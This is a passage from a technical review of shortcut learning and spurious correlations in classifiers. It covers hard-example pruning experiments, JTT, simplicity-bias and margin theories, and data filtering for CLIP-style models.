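The network misclassified almost all of these test images when the line was on the 100 hardest training images, but almost none when it was on the 100 easiest, even when the line was wide enough to be much easier to learn. Mulchandani and Kim also tried batches of 100 images of intermediate difficulty. Errors increased with difficulty, more and more steeply towards the hardest images.

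When the line was in the easy images, the network misclassified many test images with the line early in training, but these errors largely disappeared in the second half. When it was in the hardest images, the errors stayed high or increased. One explanation is that the network soon recognises the shape in an easy image, which brings the loss near zero and leaves little to gain from learning the line. A hard image keeps a high loss until the network finds something else that identifies it, and the line is the simplest clue available. In *New Technique Overcomes Spurious Correlations Problem in AI*, a press release from NC State, where both researchers work, Kim similarly hypothesises that the hardest examples can be noisy and ambiguous, and are the most likely to force a network to use irrelevant information.

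This is strong causal evidence, because the number of images with the line was the same in both cases. The result may also help explain why Yang and colleagues' ResNets barely learned small patterns, since 100 randomly chosen images include only a few very hard ones, but the two experiments used different patterns and training settings.

Mulchandani and Kim repeated the test on text. They removed every MultiNLI example with a negation word, which left 191,504 sentence pairs, and added "never" to the end of 100 contradictions. They then measured accuracy on pairs from the other two classes that also ended in "never".

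| Where "never" appears in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 67.4% |
| 100 easiest contradictions | 55.2% |
| 100 hardest contradictions | 1.0% |

The hardest examples again did far more harm, although the 100 pairs were only 0.05% of the training data. The 12-point drop in the second row suggests that easy examples also contribute to spurious correlations, at least on this task, though less than hard ones. Mulchandani and Kim conclude instead that easy examples do not contribute.

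Both tests compare small sets of altered examples that were the only source of the shortcut. They show that a few *hard* examples can create a shortcut, which strengthens the first claim. Testing the second claim requires a dataset in which many examples, both easy and hard, already have the spurious feature.

### Removing men with glasses

For that test, Mulchandani and Kim built a gender classifier from CelebA portraits. In the training set, some men wore glasses but no women did. They measured how much the model relied on the shortcut by its accuracy on women with glasses.

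Removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses raised this accuracy significantly, but even removing the easiest 97% did not improve it. The few hard examples were enough to maintain the shortcut, while the many easy ones contributed much less to it. Overall test accuracy did not fall much in either case.

It is unclear how many images the hardest tenth contained. Mulchandani and Kim write that 10% of the men in the training set wore glasses, and that the removed images were 1% of the whole set. Their appendix gives different numbers:

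| Training images | Number |
|---|---|
| Women without glasses | 5,000 |
| Men without glasses | 2,500 |
| Men with glasses | 2,500 |

By these figures, half of the 5,000 men wore glasses, and a tenth of the men with glasses is 250 images, or 2.5% of the training set. If only 10% of the men had worn glasses, a tenth of that group would have been 50 images, or 0.5%. Neither figure is 1%. The appendix seems more reliable on what the training set contained, since it lists the exact composition.

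In their conference slides, Mulchandani and Kim attribute spurious correlations to "a very small fraction" of the examples with the spurious feature. In the CelebA experiment, this fraction was one in ten, probably 250 photographs. That is a small part of the dataset, but many more than Yang and colleagues' three images.

The CelebA test is also less controlled than the CIFAR-10 test, because the men were already wearing glasses when Mulchandani and Kim scored them. A high score could mean that the face was hard to classify or that the glasses were hard to see. Mulchandani and Kim argue that their spurious features vary so little that differences in difficulty must come mostly from the core feature. This is plausible for a line that is identical in every image, but less so for glasses, which range from thin frames to dark lenses.

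### One procedure for weak shortcuts, another for strong ones

Developers often don't know which examples have the spurious feature, so Mulchandani and Kim drew lines on random CIFAR-10 images and examined where those images fell in a ranking by difficulty. When the line was a much stronger signal than the core feature, almost all the images with the line were in the easier half of the ranking, because the line made even unclear pictures easy to label. When the line was only slightly stronger, the images with it were spread evenly over the ranking. The network relied on the line in both cases, with spurious misclassification rates of 58.0% and 13.8% respectively.

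They propose a different procedure for each case:

- When the spurious signal is weak, remove the hardest examples in every class, taking the same proportion from each. This needs no group labels, since some of the removed examples will be hard ones with the spurious feature.
- When the spurious signal is strong, use group labels to find the bias-aligning groups, such as waterbirds on water, and remove the hardest examples within them.

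Using the first procedure on Waterbirds would be a mistake, because it would remove many of the bias-conflicting examples.

Mulchandani and Kim tested the first procedure on the CelebA task and on Hard ImageNet. On CelebA, it improved accuracy on women with glasses. From Hard ImageNet, they kept 59 photographs of dog sleds with little snow or other typical scenery, and 100 randomly chosen photographs of skis. They counted how many dog sleds the model labelled as skis. Removing the hardest 4% to 20% of images in each class reduced these errors.

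The Hard ImageNet test is closer to practice than a test with a drawn line, because the snow and trees were already in the photographs. It is also very small. Removing 4% of each class takes out four photographs of skis and two or three of dog sleds, so a few unusual photographs could strongly affect the result.

### Results on strong shortcuts

Mulchandani and Kim tested the second procedure on the standard versions of Waterbirds and MultiNLI. The table compares its worst-group accuracy with that of other methods. The version of DFR in the table retrains the last layer on balanced training data instead of validation data.

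| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.8% | 65.9% |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7% | 72.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 86.0% | 77.7% |
| DFR | Training and validation | 90.2% | 71.5% |
| Removing the hardest bias-aligning examples | Training and validation | 90.9% | 75.9% |

Mulchandani and Kim describe their results as state of the art, but their lead over DFR on Waterbirds is about the size of the variation between runs, and group DRO did better on MultiNLI. The results are good for such a simple method, but the method requires the same group labels as its closest competitors.

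The Waterbirds result is weak evidence that the hardest examples cause the shortcut, because the procedure also changes the group sizes. Removing half of the waterbirds on water raises the share of waterbirds that are on land from 5% to almost 10%, and removing three quarters raises it to about 17%. Mulchandani and Kim also made the two classes equal in size. Idrissi and colleagues reached 89.1% worst-group accuracy with random group balancing alone. A comparison that removed as many examples from each group, but chose them at random, would have separated the two effects.

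The evidence from MultiNLI is better on this point. Removing the hardest examples improved worst-group accuracy, but removing the easiest examples from the same groups did not. The change in group sizes therefore can't explain the whole gain.

The procedure removed more than a few examples from both datasets. Mulchandani and Kim report good results after pruning 25% to 75% on Waterbirds, before equalising the classes, and 20% to 33% on MultiNLI. These results show that the exact amount pruned is not critical, but they do not show that a small number of examples caused either shortcut.

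### Can it work without knowing the shortcut?

In the NC State press release, Kim says developers can use the technique even when they have "no idea" what spurious correlations a model relies on. If a model performs badly for unknown reasons, they could prune the hardest examples to find out whether a shortcut is the cause and, if so, remove it.

This applies only to weak shortcuts, and a developer who knows nothing about the shortcut can't easily tell whether it is weak. Fazla and Hashemi showed how harmful a wrong guess can be. They removed the 20% of examples with the highest EL2N scores from four datasets with strong shortcuts and compared this with removing a random 20%.

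| Dataset | Hardest 20% removed | Random 20% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 28.6% | 79.4% |
| cMNIST | 0.0% | 36.0% |
| MetaShift | 66.0% | 72.5% |
| UrbanCars-B | 32.7% | 61.9% |

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 51 points lower than with random pruning, while average accuracy was only three points lower. To use the technique safely, a developer would need test data in which the shortcut fails, and collecting such data usually requires some idea of what the shortcut is.

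### A partial test by other researchers

Fazla and Hashemi's own pruning method offers a partial test of the second claim. Motivated partly by Mulchandani and Kim's finding, they try to remove examples that combine an easy spurious feature with a hard core feature. The method first selects the likely bias-conflicting examples, then adds the examples whose core features seem easiest, as long as at least 40% of the data is kept.

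A useful comparison is a subset that uses true group labels to keep every bias-conflicting example and fills the remaining places at random. Each cell of the table gives the worst-group accuracy with easy core features, followed by the worst-group accuracy with random filling.

| Dataset | 80% kept | 60% kept | 40% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.7% / 81.5% | 83.5% / 83.5% | 88.6% / 86.6% |
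| cMNIST | 62.1% / 48.3% | 70.8% / 54.1% | 75.8% / 66.0% |
| MetaShift | 74.5% / 72.5% | 79.4% / 75.2% | 82.6% / 78.7% |
| UrbanCars-B | 73.9% / 70.3% | 80.4% / 72.8% | 81.9% / 76.3% |

Choosing examples with easy core features was at least as good in almost every case, and clearly better on UrbanCars-B and cMNIST when 60% of the data remained. On Waterbirds, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The comparison is imperfect because one method infers the groups and the other is given them, so the two subsets can also differ in their group proportions.

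In these results, bias-aligning examples with hard core features seem to do more harm than the others, which supports a weaker version of the second claim. If a few of these examples caused the whole shortcut, removing the hardest fifth of the data should have achieved most of the possible gain. But worst-group accuracy kept rising on cMNIST, MetaShift and UrbanCars-B as more data was removed, and it mostly rose with random filling too. In these datasets, the number of bias-aligning examples appears to matter as well as their difficulty.

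The CelebA experiment, where no woman in the training set wore glasses, most clearly supports the stronger version of the claim. Together with the experiments using drawn lines and the added word "never", it suggests that a few hard examples can dominate when nothing in the training data contradicts the shortcut. The CIFAR-10 tests also used a small network trained from scratch, so they are a poor guide to how strongly a large pretrained model would depend on its hardest examples.

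## Why some results favour removing hard examples and others keeping them

Mulchandani and Kim weakened shortcuts by removing the hardest examples, while Dharmasiri and colleagues often got more robust models by keeping them. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains on many extra copies of the examples a first model misclassifies, and this also raises worst-group accuracy. All three approaches rely on much the same signal, a model's errors partway through training, but they lead to opposite advice. Most of the conflict seems to arise because what makes an example hard differs between datasets.

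### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, start from the observation that a model with limited training fits the bias-aligning groups but not the others. Their method has two stages:

1. Train a model with ERM for a limited number of epochs, T, and collect the training examples it misclassifies. These form the error set E.
2. Train a new model on a dataset that contains each example in E u times and every other example once.

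The second model therefore minimises

$$u\sum_{i \in E} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

If the first model trains for too long, it memorises the training set and leaves the error set empty. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and did worse outside that range. Each table cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

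| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% / 97.3% | 47.2% / 95.6% | 67.9% / 82.4% | 57.4% / 92.6% |
| JTT | 86.7% / 93.3% | 81.1% / 88.0% | 72.6% / 78.6% | 69.3% / 91.1% |

JTT's gains depend on validation data with group labels. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. The size of the gains also depends on the ERM baseline. In Idrissi and colleagues' more heavily tuned comparison, JTT beat ERM by an average of only 0.6 points.

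On Waterbirds, bias-conflicting examples are not the majority of the error set. The second column below shows how common each group is in the error set relative to the training set, and the third is calculated from the group sizes.

| Group | Relative frequency in the error set | Approximate share of the error set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 15.9 times | 19% |
| Landbirds on water | 7.0 times | 27% |
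| Waterbirds on water | 2.4 times | 53% |
| Landbirds on land | 0.02 times | 1% |

More than half of the images that JTT copies are waterbirds on water, which are bias-aligning. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first model misclassifies many of them because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

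In another test, "Just Train Twice" (JTT) replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy was still 86.0%. The swap barely tested waterbirds on land, because the error set already contained 87.5% of them and the replacements were mostly the same images. But the error set contained only about one in eight of the waterbirds on water, so for that group the swap replaced hard images with ordinary ones. JTT seems to work by giving more weight to certain groups and classes, not by finding especially valuable images within them. Its success is therefore only weak evidence that hard examples are useful in themselves.

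### What makes an example hard

A difficulty score can depend on both the core and the spurious feature, because the model's prediction can depend on both. If the spurious feature is a strong signal, even a blurred waterbird is easy to classify when the background is water, and the hardest examples are mostly those without the usual background. If the spurious feature is a weak signal, it hardly affects the scores, which mainly reflect how clear the core feature is.

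Mulchandani and Kim saw this difference when they drew strong and weak lines on CIFAR-10 images, and it also appears in ordinary benchmarks. In MultiNLI, the easiest quarter of the data contains almost half of the examples with the spurious feature, while the hardest quarter contains 15%. In their CelebA task, where only men wore glasses, the men with glasses were spread evenly from easy to hard. They also tried strong regularisation and only one or two epochs of training, as JTT-style methods do to expose bias-conflicting examples, but this did not separate the people with glasses from the rest, even when half of the men wore them.

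Suppose a developer removes the hardest 200 of 1,000 training examples. In the strong condition, 950 examples are bias-aligning and 50 are bias-conflicting, and 45 of those 50 are among the hardest 200. In the weak condition, 100 examples of one class and none of the other have the spurious feature, and the feature has no effect on difficulty.

| Spurious signal | Type of example | Full set | Hardest 200 | Other 800 |
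|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Bias-aligning | 950 | 155 | 795 |
| Strong | Bias-conflicting | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Weak | Spurious feature, hard core feature | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Weak | Spurious feature, easier core feature | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Weak | No spurious feature | 900 | 180 | 720 |

With a strong signal, removing the 200 hardest examples lowers the bias-conflicting share from 5% to 0.6%, which should make the model rely more on the shortcut. Keeping only those 200 examples raises the share to 22.5%.

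When the signal is weak, removing the hardest examples leaves the spurious feature in 10% of the remaining examples, the same share as before. Pruning can therefore help only if the 20 examples with hard core features do most of the harm, as the experiments with drawn lines suggest. In that case, keeping only the hardest 200 examples would be a mistake, because it would keep all 20 and discard the 80 less harmful ones.

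The strength of the signal may be only part of the explanation. No woman in the CelebA training set wore glasses, so pruning could not remove any counterexamples to the shortcut. If 20 women had worn glasses, also spread evenly over difficulty, removing the hardest fifth would have discarded about four of them, and pruning might have helped less even with an equally weak signal.

### Which results fit

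Results on strong shortcuts mostly fit this explanation. In Fazla and Hashemi's experiments, removing the hardest fifth of Waterbirds examples did far more harm than random pruning. The harm was much smaller on MetaShift, where the correlation is weaker, but removing hard examples still did not help.

CivilComments fits the other half of the explanation, though imperfectly. Its correlation is fairly weak, and keeping the hardest 40% did worse than random pruning in Dharmasiri and colleagues' experiments, but EL2N still ranked bias-conflicting comments as harder than average. JTT's gain on CivilComments need not contradict this result. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels works about as well as group DRO on this dataset, so JTT may have helped mainly by copying toxic comments, the rarer class.

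Results on CelebA's hair-colour task appear to conflict. The shortcut is strong and JTT helped a great deal, but Dharmasiri and colleagues got much better results from the easiest examples than from the hardest. This is probably because JTT and keeping the hardest examples have opposite effects on how readily the model predicts "blond". Blond men are 10.4 times as common in JTT's error set as in the training data, and blond women 5.4 times. Given the group sizes, about 85% of the error set is blond, so JTT mostly adds weight to the rare class. Keeping the hardest 40% favours people with other hair colours who look nearly blond. This difference explains only part of the conflict.

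Signal strength also can't explain why the best rule changes within a single dataset, as it did on Waterbirds when Dharmasiri and colleagues kept 5% of the data instead of 10%.

### Label noise as a second explanation

Wrong labels could account for some of these exceptions, because a mislabelled example can look bias-conflicting. For example, a landbird on land that is labelled "waterbird" counts as a waterbird on land. Suppose 2% of the labels in each group are wrong in the strong condition above. Then 19 of the 950 bias-aligning examples appear to be bias-conflicting, and one of the 50 bias-conflicting examples appears to be bias-aligning. The apparent bias-conflicting group has 49 + 19 = 68 members, of which 28% are mislabelled.

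Any method that favours hard examples also selects a higher proportion of mislabelled ones. This may be why first dropping the hardest 3% prevented some of the collapses in Dharmasiri and colleagues' smallest subsets.

Label noise may also partly explain why the hardest images had such a large effect in Mulchandani and Kim's results. Their hardest CIFAR-10 images could include mislabelled ones. A truck labelled "cat" has no core feature that supports its label, so a line drawn on it is an unusually useful clue. Noise alone can't explain the shortcut, because the network had no line to associate with the class until they drew one.

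It is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from label noise. Freese and Theunissen point out that few pruning studies deliberately add label errors. Repeating the main experiments after people have checked the labels of the hardest examples would help measure its effect.

### Simplicity bias

According to several theories, shortcuts arise from the training set as a whole and from the way networks learn. If these theories are right, removing a few examples should rarely be enough to prevent shortcuts.

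One such theory is simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define a feature's complexity as the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature alone. A feature that is negative for one class and positive for the other needs one piece, while a feature whose classes alternate in five bands needs four.

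One experiment used images made by stacking two pictures. One class had a handwritten zero above a car, and the other had a one above a truck. Either half was enough to classify the images well, and a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy. Yet four standard networks trained on the stacked images relied entirely on the digits. Shuffling the vehicles between images had no effect on their predictions, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

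The preference persisted even when the simple feature was less reliable. In an artificial dataset, the simple feature could classify 95% of examples correctly, while each complex feature could classify all of them. Networks still used only the simple feature and reached about 95% test accuracy, even though the examples it could not classify were present throughout training.

In the stacked images, every example supports the shortcut, so removing a few, whichever they are, should change almost nothing. In the version where the shortcut is less reliable, removing the hardest examples would probably discard those it misclassifies, making it look more reliable than it is.

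Stacked pictures are an extreme case, but there is other evidence for the theory. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define simplicity bias more generally and establish it for networks with one hidden layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, studied shortcuts in four image networks and found them spread over many layers. Early layers mostly picked up the spurious feature, while later layers mostly lost the core feature. Tsoy and Konstantinov interpret this as support for simplicity bias or for excessive regularisation.

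### Geometric and statistical skews

A classifier can learn to rely on a spurious feature even when that feature is no simpler than the core feature. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study linear classifiers on tasks where the core feature separates the classes perfectly with a straight boundary. They identify two ways training can still make the classifier rely on the spurious feature.

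The first, a geometric skew, comes from how hard the examples are to separate. A maximum-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. On real images, separating more examples by core features takes larger weights. Let W_all be the size of the weights needed for the whole dataset and W_min the size needed for the bias-conflicting examples alone. If W_min is much smaller, it is cheaper to use the spurious feature for the majority and spend the core weights on the few exceptions. For a spurious feature with values of −1 and 1, its weight w_s satisfies

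$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1, \qquad r = \frac{W_{\min}}{W_{\text{all}}}$$

If r is 0.04, the spurious weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the spurious feature lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an example with a margin of 1. If r is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11.

Under this theory, a few hard examples could matter. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that the required weights grow because larger datasets contain more rare and difficult examples. If so, removing the hardest bias-aligning examples would reduce W_all and weaken the shortcut, while removing the hardest bias-conflicting examples would reduce W_min and strengthen the shortcut. Mulchandani and Kim's procedure for strong shortcuts is consistent with this, since it removes hard examples only from the bias-aligning groups.

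The second mechanism, a statistical skew, depends on the number of examples. Suppose the core and spurious features both take the values −1 and 1, and the core feature always equals the label while the spurious feature equals it 95% of the time. At the start of training, all examples have about the same loss, so the first updates increase the spurious weight by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 times as much as the core weight. Further training corrects this slowly because the gradients shrink as the loss falls. The ratio of the spurious part of the output to the core part declines only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time.

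To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a bias-aligning spurious feature and one with a bias-conflicting one. They then duplicated the bias-aligning copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication adds no new or harder images, so the geometry stays the same. Networks trained on this data still relied more on the spurious feature than networks trained on equal numbers of both kinds.

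Removing 1% of the bias-aligning copies would lower the ratio only from 10 to 9.9, and it would not matter which copies were removed. Nagarajan and colleagues' upper limit on the spurious part grows with the logarithm of this ratio, so even halving the number of bias-aligning copies would lower the limit by only about 30%.

### The preference for large margins

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute shortcut learning more directly to the learning rule. In their linear task, which resembles Idrissi and colleagues' artificial problem, the core feature equals the label in every example, so no example has a harder core feature than another. The spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time but is ten times as large as the core feature, and 298 further inputs are noise. A linear model trained on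 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the spurious correlation was reversed.

The model relies on the spurious feature because training with gradient descent and cross-entropy pushes it towards the maximum-margin classifier, which favours small weights. A weight of 0.1 on the spurious feature gives a bias-aligning example the same margin as a weight of 1 on the core feature. The model can then use noise to memorise the bias-conflicting examples. Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier favours this combination when the spurious feature is large enough and there are few bias-conflicting examples relative to the number of noise inputs. An excess of parameters can't explain the result, because the model had fewer parameters than examples.

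A model that memorises the counterexamples to a shortcut can therefore keep using the shortcut. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about neural networks, whose training loss can reach zero once they have memorised the exceptions, leaving no pressure to learn a better rule. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this memorisation to a small share of a network's neurons.

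Removing a few bias-aligning examples would do little in Puli and colleagues' task, while removing bias-conflicting ones would leave the model fewer examples to memorise and make the shortcut easier to rely on. Puli and colleagues change the loss instead of the data. Their loss falls as an example's margin grows towards a threshold and rises beyond it, which encourages equal margins for all examples. In their linear task, a classifier with exactly equal margins must ignore the spurious feature as long as there are more examples than input dimensions. On image and language benchmarks, such losses matched or beat two-stage methods such as JTT.

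### A proof for the XOR model

Linear models do not cover the case where the core feature requires a more complex rule. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a network with one hidden layer and three relevant inputs, each −1 or 1. The label follows the exclusive-or (XOR) rule, so it is 1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they match. Neither input predicts the label by itself. The third input is the spurious feature, which agrees with the label in all but a share λ of examples.

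They prove that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, learns in two phases:

1. The spurious feature grows exponentially fast, at a rate proportional to about ½ − λ. The XOR feature also grows, but it starts far behind.
2. The network now classifies the bias-aligning examples confidently, so their gradients shrink. This slows the spurious feature but nearly stops the XOR feature.

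Accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group, even with enough data to learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent. Every training step uses new examples, so the network never trains on the same hard example twice.

Removing a few examples should barely change how fast the shortcut grows early in training. This rate depends on ½ − λ, where λ is the fraction of bias-conflicting examples. With 950 bias-aligning and 50 bias-conflicting examples, λ is 0.05 and ½ − λ is 0.45. Removing 20 bias-aligning examples lowers ½ − λ only to 0.449, while removing 750 lowers it to 0.30 because λ rises to 0.2. LaBonte and Muthukumar therefore expect group balancing to slow the shortcut's early growth. They also point out that JTT's first model must train at least until the end of the first phase, or its errors may not identify the minority examples.

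The proof covers only extreme correlations, in which λ shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with a larger, constant λ, the network eventually learned XOR, although some neurons kept the spurious feature.

### Whether the views exclude each other

The two views conflict only in their strong forms. Shortcuts arise in Puli and colleagues' task and in the XOR model, neither of which contains unusually hard examples, so a handful of hard examples can't be responsible in every case. But theories based only on proportions and the learning rule don't explain why drawing the same line on the 100 hardest CIFAR-10 images did far more harm than drawing it on the 100 easiest.

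The views can also describe different stages of training. Simplicity bias could explain why Mulchandani and Kim's network at first relied on a line drawn on easy images, and the lack of hard examples could explain why that reliance did not last.

To separate the two, an experimenter would start with correctly labelled images and score the difficulty of the core feature in each before adding any shortcut. They would then add a strong shortcut at random, so that easy and hard images were equally likely to have it, and include some counterexamples. Each change below would keep all the counterexamples.

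| Change | Prediction if a few hard examples sustain the shortcut | Prediction if proportions and the learning rule do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hardest 2% of bias-aligning examples | Large improvement | Almost no change |
| Remove a random 2% | Little change | Almost no change |
| Remove a random 80% | Limited improvement, since some hard examples remain | Large improvement |
| Keep all the data but use a loss that favours equal margins | Limited improvement | Large improvement |

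In the closest existing experiment, Mulchandani and Kim compared removing hard examples with removing easy ones from the same MultiNLI groups, but they removed far more than 2%.

The glasses task had both a weak signal and no counterexamples, so the explanation based on signal strength needs a separate test. Researchers could vary signal strength and the presence of counterexamples independently, removing the hardest examples each time. If signal strength is what matters, pruning should help when the signal is weak, even if the training set includes some women with glasses.

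## Curating web-scale and multi-source training data

Image-text models such as CLIP train on hundreds of millions of web images with captions instead of class labels. Nobody has listed the groups or spurious features in these datasets, so developers can't balance them as they would balance Waterbirds. They curate more coarsely, by choosing which sources to include and then filtering the image-caption pairs with simple rules or a small model that scores each pair once.

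CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, that turn pictures and captions into comparable embeddings. Training makes each picture's embedding more similar to its own caption's embedding than to those of other captions in the batch. To test the model on a benchmark, researchers write a caption for every class, such as "a photo of a dog sled", and take the class whose caption is most similar to the picture as the model's answer. This is called zero-shot testing because the model never trains on the benchmark's labels.

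### Effective robustness

CLIP stood out for how little accuracy it lost under distribution shift. Most ImageNet-trained models scored about 12 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, while CLIP scored only 6 points lower. Raw OOD accuracy is a poor way to compare such models, because among ImageNet-trained models it rises with ImageNet accuracy. Effective robustness is OOD accuracy above what in-distribution accuracy predicts:

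$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

Here β is a curve fitted to many ImageNet-trained models. If such models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet typically score 63% on ImageNet-V2, a CLIP model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNet-V2 has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points.

Random pruning lowers both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, at least on the ImageNet shifts tested so far. A pruning method can therefore raise effective robustness only by changing the distribution of the training data.

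A model can have high effective robustness without being accurate, since a model that guesses at random loses no accuracy under a shift. For models trained on web data, ImageNet is only a reference point. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quality Not Quantity* that it is unclear what "in-distribution" means for these models, so effective robustness compares their accuracy on two related test sets.

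### Tracing CLIP's robustness to its data

CLIP differed from ImageNet-trained models in the size of its training set, the kinds of images in it, the use of captions in training and in testing, and the contrastive loss, which compares matching and mismatched image-caption pairs. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to separate the effects of these differences on robustness.

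To isolate the effect of captions, researchers needed images with both captions and class labels. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained some networks on the captions and others on the labels. Both groups of networks followed roughly the same trend under distribution shift, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

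They also tried the reverse, removing most of the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP does become more robust. They first trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the captions.

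The other possible causes also failed to explain the robustness. Contrastive losses gave little or no effective robustness when the training images came from ImageNet, and changing the wording of the test captions had no more effect than mixing in random guesses. Results from random pruning had already made training set size an unlikely cause. Fang and colleagues conclude that the more diverse training distribution was the main cause. Captions helped indirectly, by letting people gather varied images without labeling them consistently.

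The experiments make a convincing case by ruling out other explanations, though some of the models were weak. The model trained on full Flickr captions reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and differences in robustness are harder to see at low accuracy. The experiments also do not show which property of web data matters.

### Mixing sources can dilute robustness

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether combining sources to increase diversity improves robustness, using six sources of 5 to 15 million image-text pairs each: YFCC, LAION (filtered web images), Conceptual Captions (also from web pages), Reddit, Shutterstock and Wikipedia. No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch and Reddit the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, while all six followed the same trend on ImageNet-V2.

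A model trained on 7.5 million image-text pairs each from YFCC and LAION had effective robustness between that of models trained on 15 million pairs from either source alone, so mixing the sources didn't combine their strengths. Training on all 30 million pairs also gave intermediate robustness. Changing the ratio of the two sources moved the result smoothly from one source's trend to the other's.

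Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a linear model of two classes. Let θ be the direction that separates the classes in the training data, and let θ_ref and θ_shift be the corresponding directions in the reference and shifted test sets. If the signal is equally strong in both test sets, the two accuracies are related by

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}) \approx \frac{\cos(\theta_{\text{shift}},\theta)}{\cos(\theta_{\text{ref}},\theta)}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ref}})$$

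where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The size of the training set doesn't appear, which fits the finding about random pruning.

Suppose the reference direction is at 0 degrees and the shifted direction is at 60. Source A points at 0 degrees and gives a slope of 0.50, while source B points at 30 degrees and gives a slope of 1. An equal mixture points at 15 degrees and gives a slope of 0.73. Models with 84% accuracy on the reference set then have shifted-set accuracy of 69% with source A, 84% with source B and 77% with the mixture.

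The mixture is worse than the best single source for any one shift, but it may be a sensible compromise when a model will face several shifts. Adding data can also raise OOD accuracy even if effective robustness falls. Developers can estimate the effect of a new source with little compute, because averaging the outputs of separately trained models gave the same trend as training one model on the combined data.

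The same theory gives a reason to filter. If a developer has a more robust model and is more likely to keep training examples that agree with it, the slope moves from that of the unfiltered data towards that of the existing model, but not beyond it. LAION's creators did something similar when they used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs whose image and caption didn't match well.

### Filtering billions of pairs

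Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, set up a benchmark in which the model and the amount of training stay fixed and only the dataset changes. The largest version starts from 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Every model sees 12.8 billion examples during training, so a smaller subset simply repeats more often. The main filters were:

- Basic rules: keep English captions of reasonable length and images that are not too small or too elongated.
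- CLIP score: keep the pairs whose image and caption embeddings are most similar according to an existing CLIP model.
- Text-based: keep captions that contain the name of an ImageNet class.
- Image-based: group the images into 100,000 clusters and keep the clusters closest to ImageNet's training images.

The best dataset at the largest scale, DataComp-1B, contains the pairs that passed both the image-based filter and a CLIP score filter that keeps the top 30%. The table compares models of the same size after the same amount of training. The last column is the average over six shifted test sets, including ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. The DFN-2B row comes from later work that used the same benchmark.

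| Training set | Pairs | ImageNet | Shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered pool | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 61.2% |
| LAION's filtering rule | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 63.7% |
| CLIP score, top 30% | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 65.5% |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 67.9% |
| DFN-2B | about 2 billion | 81.4% | 68.8% |
| OpenAI's original CLIP data | 0.4 billion | 75.5% | 64.9% |

Discarding almost 90% of the pool raised accuracy by 6.7 points on the shifted sets and by 6.9 points on ImageNet, so the filter seems to have improved the model overall without reducing the accuracy it loses under shift. OpenAI's data and the data selected by LAION's rule can be compared more directly, because both gave 75.5% accuracy on ImageNet. OpenAI's data did 1.2 points better on the shifted sets.

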